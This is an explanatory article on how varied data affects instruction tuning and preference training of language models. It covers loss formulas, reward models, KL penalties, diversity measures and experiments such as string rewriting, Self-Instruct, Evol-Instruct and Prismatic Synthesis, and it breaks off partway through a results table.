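# Data diversity in instruction tuning and preference training of language models

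## What instruction tuning is and what varied data means

Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained language model on pairs of instructions and answers, so that the model follows instructions. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and by default such a model continues whatever text it gets. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then, usually, on preference data, which records which of two or more answers to a prompt a person or another model judged better. Data diversity is the variety within those examples. Researchers often credit it with helping models on tasks they weren't trained on, but they use the word "diversity" for several properties of a dataset, and an experiment on one may be weak evidence about the others.

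### From a pretrained model to an assistant

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert compares how two models respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an executive order, along with fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

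The first stage of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given answers. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y1 to yT, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

SFT loss = − [ log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1) ]

Each term is the log-probability of the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a token, that token adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). After training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds 0.22. Pretraining uses the same loss, but in instruction tuning developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model isn't trained to write prompts. Varied prompts therefore affect training only by changing the contexts in which the model learns its answers.

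SFT shows a model answers to copy. It has no way to show that one acceptable answer is better than another, and this is what preference data adds. The usual tool is a reward model, a language model whose output layer developers have replaced so that it gives a single score r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

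P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) ) )

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that judges choose A about 73% of the time. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the judge's choice, so here it is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. If half of the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. The same is true if no annotator has a preference, so a single score per answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

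In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The standard early example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its training used about 13,000 prompts with answers to copy, 33,000 with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote the answers to copy and ranked the others.

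### KL divergence, the penalty and distillation

Left alone, reinforcement learning can carry the model a long way from where it started, so developers subtract a penalty for the distance. They measure that distance with KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P × log( P / Q )

Suppose a model can only answer yes or no. Before training, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5 (Q), and afterwards it gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1 (P). Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If training had changed nothing, the result would be zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, and the direction matters in practice.

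The full objective is to maximise the average reward minus β × KL(model‖reference). The reference is usually the SFT model, and β is a number that the developer picks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a derivation of the exact solution:

best probability of answer y = reference probability of y × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the yes/no model starts at 0.5 for each answer and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the best policy outputs yes 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. The reward is the same in both cases, but with the smaller β the model almost never answers no. Preference training can thus reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the training data are varied.

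SFT also amounts to minimising a KL divergence, but in the other direction, from the distribution behind the training answers to the model. This loss grows large whenever the model gives almost no probability to an answer that occurs in the data, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more answers. Reinforcement learning with the penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the best policy above. Lambert explains that this direction lets a model concentrate on one kind of good answer and give little probability to the rest.

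Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers and the student is trained on them with SFT. In another version, the student learns to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at every position, which is equivalent to minimising KL(teacher‖student) because the teacher is fixed. Most instruction data now come from stronger models, so the variety of an SFT dataset depends heavily on what people ask the teacher to write.

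### The things that can vary

A hypothetical dataset has four records. Each prompt reads "Summarise this email", followed by a different customer's complaint about a late parcel. Each has one answer, a single sentence that begins "The customer wants". One annotator has compared each answer with a longer alternative and picked the short one every time. This dataset is very uniform, and there are at least seven separate ways to make it more varied.

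| What varies | The change | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two prompts ask for a French translation instead | The emails, one answer each, the annotator |
| Wording of prompts | "Summarise this email" becomes "What does this person want?" or "Give me the gist" | The task, the emails, every answer |
| Topics of prompts | The complaints concern a parcel, a tax bill, a school and a broken lift | The task, the instruction, the form of the answers |
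| Answers per prompt | Each email gets three summaries | All four prompts |
| Wording of answers | The four summaries stop sharing one sentence pattern | All four prompts, one answer each |
| Annotators | Four people judge the pairs instead of one | Every word of the prompts and answers |
| Settings | A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) or a list of tools the model could call comes before each email | The emails, the answers, the judgements |

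The separation is not perfect. A new topic requires new content in the answers, even if their form stays the same. Writing three summaries of an email instead of one triples the number of answers, but adds little variety if the summaries are nearly identical.

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found no generally accepted measure of how diverse an instruction dataset is. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes lexical measures, which compare the words that texts share, and attribute measures, which rely on labels such as task or topic that a person or a model attaches to each example. A third family uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together.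 "Summarise this email" and "Give me the gist of this message" share almost no words, so a lexical measure counts them as different, while a good embedding places them close together. A common summary figure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the dataset. A pair's similarity is near 1 when its two embeddings point in almost the same direction. Embeddings need no hand-made labels, but they can miss distinctions that matter in a special field, such as which technique a program uses.

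A dataset without duplicates can still lack diversity. A thousand parcel complaints, all different, still teach one narrow thing. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, distinguishes redundancy from a lack of diversity, and notes that some studies count diversity as part of data quality while others treat the two as separate. A claim that quality matters more than diversity can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

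People often treat coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the whole range of inputs that matter, as part of diversity. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's own customers, both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts, and annotators preferred the finished InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The team concluded that the public collections were not diverse enough. The results fit equally well with a narrower explanation, that the collections had many tasks but too few of the kinds customers wanted. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to mark automatically, and two of these, classification and question answering, made up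 only about 18% of what customers asked for, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI's training prompts, by contrast, came largely from the same source as its test prompts. If so, adding another hundred classification tasks to FLAN and T0 would probably not have helped.

### What a fixed budget buys

Examples cost money, so nobody can increase everything in the table at once. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $1 each, $10,000 pays for one judgement on each of 10,000 prompts, or ten on each of 1,000 prompts, since five answers make ten pairs to compare. The same money could instead buy 1,000 good judgements at $10 each from people who know the subject.

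Ranking produces many comparisons from a single prompt, but 36 comparisons between summaries of one email can't replace 36 different emails. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, which overlapped heavily. When the team shuffled these into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones) in a single pass. The team therefore had to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training item.

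AI judges make preference data cheaper, but they don't make the annotators more varied. A judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent, so the same $10,000 buys over a million of them, and the savings can pay for more prompts and answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while model-made preference data have low noise and high bias, and a million verdicts from one model all share that model's quirks.

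Quality also trades off against variety, because the usual way to raise average quality is to discard the weaker examples. AlpaGasus used ChatGPT to rate the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, an early set of model-written instructions, and kept the 9,000 highest-rated. GPT-4 rated the model trained on this subset above the one trained on the full set. But the filtering also narrowed the data, which Havrilla and colleagues say made the model worse at coding.

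Whether to spend a data budget on more tasks or on more examples of each task seems to depend on the skill. Experiments with Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks, favour more tasks. Adding tasks improved results on unseen ones, while going beyond 64 examples per task did little or nothing. Wang and colleagues, however, report an experiment in which general assistant ability rose quickly with the first 1,000 or so examples and slowly after that, while mathematics and programming kept improving as the data grew. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics may therefore benefit from buying more problems of the same kind.

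### Proxies, Goodhart's law and the usual tests

All of these methods train on a stand-in for what the developer wants. A reward model is a proxy metric, an imperfect measure that training improves in place of the true one, called the golden metric. InstructGPT-style reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other annotators 70% of the time. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In training this appears as over-optimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while the golden metric improves for a time and then gets worse. Overfitting is a different failure, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward only partly matches what the developer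 wants. Distillation has its own version of over-optimisation, called teacher hacking, in which the student gets closer to the teacher while moving away from the distribution that the teacher stands in for.

The tests that researchers use to compare instruction-tuned models are also proxies. Three recur in work on data diversity, and all three use a language model as the judge. In MT-Bench, the judge grades answers in two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale. AlpacaEval reports how often the judge picks a model's answer over a reference model's answer to the same instruction. Arena-Hard, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, has GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 500 hard prompts with answers from a different version of GPT-4. The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

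The case for using language models as judges rests mainly on their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Matching people's preferences is a weaker result than telling correct answers from wrong ones. *JudgeBench* (2024) is a benchmark for the judges themselves. One judge it tested, Arena-Hard, writes its own answer to the question before comparing the two candidates. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, this judge scored between 50.65 and 75.00, while random guessing would score about 50.

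The scores also cover a narrow range of skills. Lambert warns that a few thousand SFT examples can raise a model's scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench without a matching gain in harder abilities. When the model that wrote the training answers also judges the test, part of a high score may reflect the trained model's resemblance to the judge. These tests also normally grade one answer per prompt, so a model that would give the same good reply a hundred times can score as well as one that would give a hundred different good replies. None of the three tests can therefore detect a loss of response diversity.

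## More kinds of instruction: the string-rewriting experiments

Researchers first studied variety in instruction tuning by counting tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 datasets, wrote instructions for them and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. To test their model, FLAN, on one type of task, they trained a version on only the other types. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 137-billion-parameter FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Results on three held-out clusters generally improved as the team added training clusters, and had not levelled off at seven, the most the team tried. But instruction tuning made results on unseen tasks worse in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

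Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also used 62 datasets, covering 12 tasks, and held out four of the tasks. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. They also varied the wording of prompts while keeping the datasets fixed. Increasing the number of prompt templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Wei and colleagues had seen almost no effect from extra templates. The T0 team suggests that the results differ because its own templates varied more in length and style.

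A year later, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) raised the count to 1,616 tasks and used 757 of them for training in English. Each doubling of the number of training tasks added roughly the same amount to the ROUGE-L score (word overlap with a reference answer) on unseen tasks. T5-large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the bigger T5-3B trained on 128 tasks (48.4). An 11-billion-parameter version, Tk-Instruct, beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points.

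None of these experiments isolates the effect of variety. The plateau at 64 examples per task makes quantity an unlikely explanation for the gains in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. But a new task also brings new topics and answer formats, and raises the chance that some training task resembles a test task.

### Trading examples for rules

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, replaced language with a string-rewriting task they could control completely. The model receives a rule, which serves as the instruction, and a string, which serves as the input, so the team could vary either one separately. Given the rule "iss → art" and the string "mississippi", the model should output "martissippi", because the rule applies only to the leftmost match.

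The task comes from Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of such rules that a machine applies until none fits or a stop rule ends the run. Markov algorithms can carry out any computation, which the team offers as a reason to think the task is general. This reason is weak because the computing power comes from long chains of rules, and these models learned to apply one rule at a time.

The team trained small, six-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on a fixed total of one million examples, so more rules meant fewer strings per rule. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules the models had never seen. No model trained on fewer than 300 rules learned to apply a new rule, despite seeing more than 3,000 examples of each training rule, while every model trained on 1,000 rules or more did, even when each rule appeared in only a handful of examples. The change is abrupt,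 and the paper places it at about 400 rules in one passage and about 500 in another.

A likely explanation is that a model with few rules can do well in training by memorising what to do for each one, which stops working when there are too many. Zhang and colleagues offer no theory, but experiments on in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt) are consistent with this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models in several artificial settings moving from memorising to generalising as their training tasks become more varied. The length of training may matter too. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), which also used synthetic text, an intermediate level of variety was best when training was short, and the most varied data was best only with enough training. The string-rewriting models were trained for 50 passes over their data, which is a large number.

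### Rules that are too alike

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions and distinguished the number of tasks from how much the tasks differed. As the training functions differed more from one another, the models switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all linear functions.

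The string-rewriting team had tested something similar by restricting the patterns in the rules. One family of patterns repeated each letter (aaabbbccc), another repeated a block (abcabc), and a third ran a block forwards and backwards (abccbaabc). More repetitions made a family more restricted. Models trained on a single, heavily restricted family could apply new rules of the same kind, but they always scored zero on less restricted ones. Mixing repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Adding the mirrored patterns did, provided that training covered more than 500 rules. A large number of rules was therefore necessary but not sufficient. The experiment doesn't show whether any third family would have helped or whether mirrored patterns in particular supply something that the others lack. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic diversity, although the strings have no meaning and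 the patterns differ only in shape.

Real datasets are also lopsided, with a few very common tasks and many rare ones. To imitate this, the team kept the total at a million examples but gave some rules far more of them than others. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell steeply with 1,000 rules but hardly changed with 10,000 or 100,000. The rarest rules have almost no examples when the imbalance is large, so 1,000 rules can have the effect of fewer than 500.

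In another version, some rules did not apply to the given string, and the correct output was the unchanged string. For example, the rule "iss → art" leaves "canada" unchanged. Models needed about as many rules as before, and those trained on too few returned every string unchanged. If the rule did not apply in half the test cases, such a model would score 50% without ever making a replacement, and the average score would hide the failure.

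The least noticed result in the paper concerns the inputs. The team varied how many times the pattern occurred in each training string, and then tested on strings with anywhere from 1 to 20 occurrences. These are the accuracies:

| Occurrences in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
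| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With 500 rules, varied strings raised accuracy from at most 7% to 62%. Along each column, the strings change but the instructions stay the same, although the paper presents this result as more evidence for varied instructions. The number of rules a model needs therefore depends on how varied the inputs are, so the figure of 400 or 500 can't be assumed to hold for a real dataset.

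### From strings to code and general assistants

All of those models started from random weights. The team also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, on a harder task, because pretrained models can already replace strings. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters in the alphabet. Replacing "dog" with "cat" in "The dog slept", with a shift of three, gives "The fdw slept". The main training sets held 40,000 examples each. When trained on few distinct instructions, Llama-2 was right only when there was nothing to replace. More varied instructions improved its results on new words.

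The follow-up, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), moved to practical data. The team trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a pretrained code model, on 20,000 examples and averaged its scores on four coding tests. Training on code examples alone gave an average of 64.2. Replacing 2,000 of them with general instructions from Alpaca raised the average to 67.1, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5.

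Zhang and colleagues stress that 67.1 is also higher than the 66.4 they got from 75,000 code examples. That gap is too small to rely on, because exchanging 500 Alpaca examples for 500 reasoning examples at the larger budget moved the average by 1.3 points. The gain at a fixed 20,000 examples is more convincing, because a second model, CodeQwen-7B, improved by nearly the same amount (65.4 to 68.1) with the same 10% share of Alpaca.

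For general assistants, they started with UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and mixed in OpenOrca, which covers a wider range of instructions. The base model was Mistral-7B. IFEval tests how precisely a model follows instructions, and the last column gives the average score on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | IFEval | Other tests |
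|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract + 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract + 10,000 OpenOrca | 40.8 | 51.9 |

The team concludes that diversity matters more than quantity for general-purpose models. The IFEval results clearly support this, since using four times as much UltraInteract did not raise the score, while a mixture of the original size raised it by more than 18 points. On the other tests, quantity helped more. Quadrupling UltraInteract added 4.3 points, and mixing added 1.7.

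In earlier work with natural text, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from physics to cooking. They fine-tuned another on 2,000 wikiHow articles, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Both sources have good answers. ChatGPT graded the two models' helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. Using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data brought no further improvement.

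The team warns that the two sources may differ in other ways, and answer length is one of them. In LIMA's main training set, wikiHow answers average about 1,800 tokens and Stack Exchange answers about 525, so the comparison changed the answers as well as the prompts. The test prompts came from Reddit and the researchers themselves, and not all of them were "how to" questions, so how well each source covered the test prompts could explain part of the result.

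Another experiment in the paper has fewer of these problems. LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples, none of them a conversation. When Zhou and colleagues added just 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, though the test covered only ten conversations.

### What pretraining already supplies

Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse. Zhou and colleagues explain such results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a six-layer model that starts from random weights is weak evidence of how much variety an assistant needs, because that model has to learn the skill itself from the tuning data.

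In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that training on a single narrow task can be enough to get a pretrained model to follow general instructions. They compared models trained this way with a model instruction-tuned on about 1,000 LIMA examples, using the general prompts of AlpacaEval, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time with no tuning, 23.7% after training on 1,000 school mathematics problems and 22.9% after training on 571 poems. The poetry model gave a normal prose answer when asked how US states got their names. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves.

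So a pretrained model can follow many kinds of instruction after training on only one, which the string-rewriting models never did. Hewitt and colleagues won 24.4% of comparisons without further training, by applying three handwritten rules to the base model's word probabilities. But these scores are low. The mathematics model was trained on nearly as many examples as the LIMA model and still lost about three comparisons in four. Varied data appear to have improved quality a lot, although LIMA's examples were also written or chosen to sound like an assistant, and the mathematics problems were not.

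Later work supports the superficial alignment hypothesis only in part. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that programs of a few kilobytes can adapt pretrained models to perform strongly in mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough to make a base model safe but left a gap on mathematics and truthfulness tests. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training left the models' internal representation of a text largely intact, but that in some models less information was available at the point where they answered.

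If pretraining supplies most of the skill, adding tasks should help most in models trained from scratch, and recent results tend to support this. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), raising the number of distinct pretraining tasks from 5 to tens of thousands took models that make predictions from tables of data from barely better than chance to good on unfamiliar tables. The effects look much smaller in models that are already pretrained. In *Forge* (2026), reinforcement learning on 10 tasks gave a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, against 53.0 for 3 tasks with over three times as much data on each. In an experiment in *MESA* (2026), a robotics benchmark, adding demonstrations of 736 extra tasks to the fine-tuning of two pretrained models gave no consistent gain. However, those tasks reused the same verbs with different objects,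 so they may have been too alike to help, as with the restricted families of rules.

Pretrained models can still fail the way the string-rewriting models did. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every training prompt called the four moves up, down, left and right. When the test prompts used numbers instead (1 for up, 2 for down and so on), success fell to nearly zero. When the team scored answers to these new prompts by the old words, success was almost as high as on the training version. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they kept answering with the old words. A model can fit its SFT data without using a part of the prompt that never changes. Early in training the models had mostly used the numbers when asked, so training on one fixed instruction had removed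 an ability they already had.

The remedy was to name the moves with four random words in each training example and explain them in the prompt. This greatly improved results with unseen names and barely lowered results on the original version. It also helps explain why narrow training did so little harm in the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues. Their mathematics model used the style of its training answers on prompts that resembled mathematics problems, and answered most others normally. Narrow data may therefore do the most damage on prompts that look like the training prompts but ask for something different. Lin and colleagues had a separate problem with harder puzzles, which had larger grids or a second box. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers produced the main improvement on these.

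## Writing varied instructions with a model: Self-Instruct and its successors

People who write instructions for a dataset tend to choose familiar tasks, and every new task costs money. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks with their labmates, then used GPT-3 to generate the rest from those. Many later methods keep the same basic loop, in which a model writes new instructions from old ones and a filter removes the bad ones. They differ mainly in how they steer the model away from what it has already written.

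### From 175 tasks to 52,000 instructions

Each seed task had one instruction and one worked example. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes an input (if the task needs one) and an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first, because otherwise most inputs fall under a single label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.
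4. A filter adds the instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. "Write a poem about cats" and "Write a poem about dogs" share four words out of five, which gives 0.8, so the filter would reject the second. Paraphrases score low, as they do on other lexical measures. The filter therefore removes near-copies but keeps reworded versions of the same task, and it sometimes discards an instruction on a new topic because its wording is similar to an existing one.

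The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects (such as "write a story"), covered only 14% of the instructions, which is some evidence of variety. Quality was poor. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

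Training GPT-3 on these data still raised its ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. The 33-point gain probably overstates how much GPT-3 learned from the instructions, because the untuned model tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and fail to stop at the right point. A better comparison is GPT-3 trained on 50,000 examples from the T0 collection, which has human-written instructions. That model scored 37.9.

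Adding instructions beyond the first 16,000 barely improved human ratings on 252 new requests of the kind users might make, and the gains on *Super-NaturalInstructions* levelled off after a few hundred instructions. Keeping the instructions but replacing the answers with ones from a stronger InstructGPT model improved the human ratings by 10%. These experiments varied the amount of data and the quality of the answers but not the filter, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

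### Why a model repeats itself

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation after each request. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The share was about 4% when they asked for sustainable packaging ideas instead.

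Each call starts with an empty context, so the model has no record of its earlier answers and keeps repeating its most probable ideas. If a model produces one idea 2% of the time and another once in 100,000 attempts, then in 1,000 attempts the common idea appears about 20 times, while the rare one has about a 1% chance of appearing. Preference training can make this worse by concentrating probability on a few good answers. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), the most useful synthetic data are often rare and difficult cases, such as adversarial requests or a user's long, unresolved confusion, which ordinary sampling seldom produces.

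Lingo and Chhajer argue that raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, changes the wording but not the ideas. They couldn't test this on gpt-5-mini, which didn't offer the setting. Their method combines three other remedies. For each idea, the model estimates the probability that another model would generate it, and the program discards the idea if the estimate is 10% or more. The program also rejects an idea if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any accepted idea is 0.85 or higher. Finally, it rewrites the prompt for every batch, listing recent ideas to avoid and categories that need more, and sometimes adding an odd constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to make.

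With all three remedies, 0.0% of late ideas duplicated early ones, against 5.6% for plain repeated prompting. This result is partly built in, because the filter removes the same kind of pair that the measure counts as a duplicate, but it held when the team measured similarity with a different embedding model. The number of clusters of related ideas is better evidence. The full method produced 17 or 18 clusters in every run, while plain prompting produced between 2 and 17. Neither rejecting duplicates nor rewriting the prompt was enough alone. All of these figures describe only the ideas, not a model trained on them.

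### Rewriting prompts and inventing people

Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), gets new prompts by rewriting old ones. It began with the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had produced with the Self-Instruct approach and a stronger OpenAI model. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT applied one of six operations, chosen at random, to every instruction. Five of them make a prompt harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning or adding material such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new prompt in the same domain but on a rarer topic. A filter then removes failed rewrites, including those that add nothing and those that ChatGPT could answer only with a short apology.

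The process produced 250,000 instructions. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, WizardLM, on 70,000 of them and compared it with Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. Human judges preferred WizardLM by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own 218 test prompts and by 3.8 points on Vicuna's 80. The evidence for greater diversity is a scatter plot in which the new instructions look more spread out than Alpaca's or the users'. The spread is not quantified, and distances in this kind of plot can be misleading.

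Only about one rewrite in six aimed at breadth, so the gain may come mostly from difficulty. However, *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) attributes declines in performance to overly complex instructions. It compared instructions rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter one, and training on the smaller model's instructions gave significantly better results on IFEval.

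Persona Hub is a collection of a billion short descriptions of people, used to vary who is supposedly asking for something. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) generated it from web pages in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. Adding a different description to each request, such as asking for a mathematics problem for a nurse or a lorry driver, pushes the model towards different topics. According to a summary by the teaching site DAIR.AI, *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.07 million such problems scored 64.9% on MATH, a test of competition problems, matching a version of GPT-4. But different personas may still produce similar problems, and that score alone doesn't show how much the personas helped.

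*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. With fewer than 5,000 problems, personas did better than the other methods, including plain few-shot prompting. The advantage then shrank, and by about 100,000 problems personas and few-shot prompting performed equally well.

The team also built two sets of 100,000 problems, one from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and the other from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. Models trained on 50,000 problems from the first set scored 63.5 on unfamiliar mathematics tests, against 42.1 for the second. Changing the person in a problem about discounts probably doesn't change how it is solved. The comparison puts personas at a disadvantage, though, because 100 example problems is very few. It shows that personas can't replace varied examples, but they might still help when combined with them.

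### Looking for what is missing

Jung and colleagues designed Prismatic Synthesis to vary what a model learns from each example. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on an example would move a model's parameters. If A is a training example and B a test example, then approximately

drop in loss on B after training on A ∝ gradient of A · gradient of B

The product is large when the two gradients point the same way. A model learns nearly the same thing from two problems with nearly identical gradients, even if one is about trains and the other about cakes. The team computes gradients with a model of only half a billion parameters and compresses each to 1,024 numbers.

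The method groups the existing problems into clusters with similar gradients. A larger model then writes new problems from five existing ones, and the method keeps only those in sparse clusters. These steps repeat until the dataset is large enough. The diversity score, G-Vendi, is roughly the number of distinct directions among the gradients. It equals 1 if all the gradients are the same and 100 if 100 gradients are all at right angles to each other. Across mathematics datasets of 100,000 examples each, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with results on unfamiliar tests, compared with 0.75 for the same formula applied to embeddings. On tests similar to the training data, the amount of data mattered more.

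With plain prompting and with personas, results stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 problems, whereas with Prismatic Synthesis they kept improving beyond that. The final set had a million problems, with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 75.3 on seven mathematics tests. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on solutions from a 671-billion-parameter teacher, averaged 72.8. Diversity can't be credited with the whole gap, because the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, Prismatic Synthesis kept only problems on which at least two of three solutions agreed.

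*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FAC Synthesis, probably the strongest method from that year. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, for example, responds to text about cheating in exams. The method lists the features that appear in a large body of text relevant to the task but never in the current dataset. For each missing feature, a model writes a few candidate examples, and the program picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The program then gives the model both as a guide for writing new examples, and keeps those that activate the feature strongly.

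The team compared the method with seven others. The table shows the results for three of them, including SynAlign, the closest competitor on two of the three tests. Toxicity detection is scored out of 100, and the last column gives the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Method | Toxicity detection | Reward model accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
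| Evol-Instruct | 49.5 | 66.0 | 7.4 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
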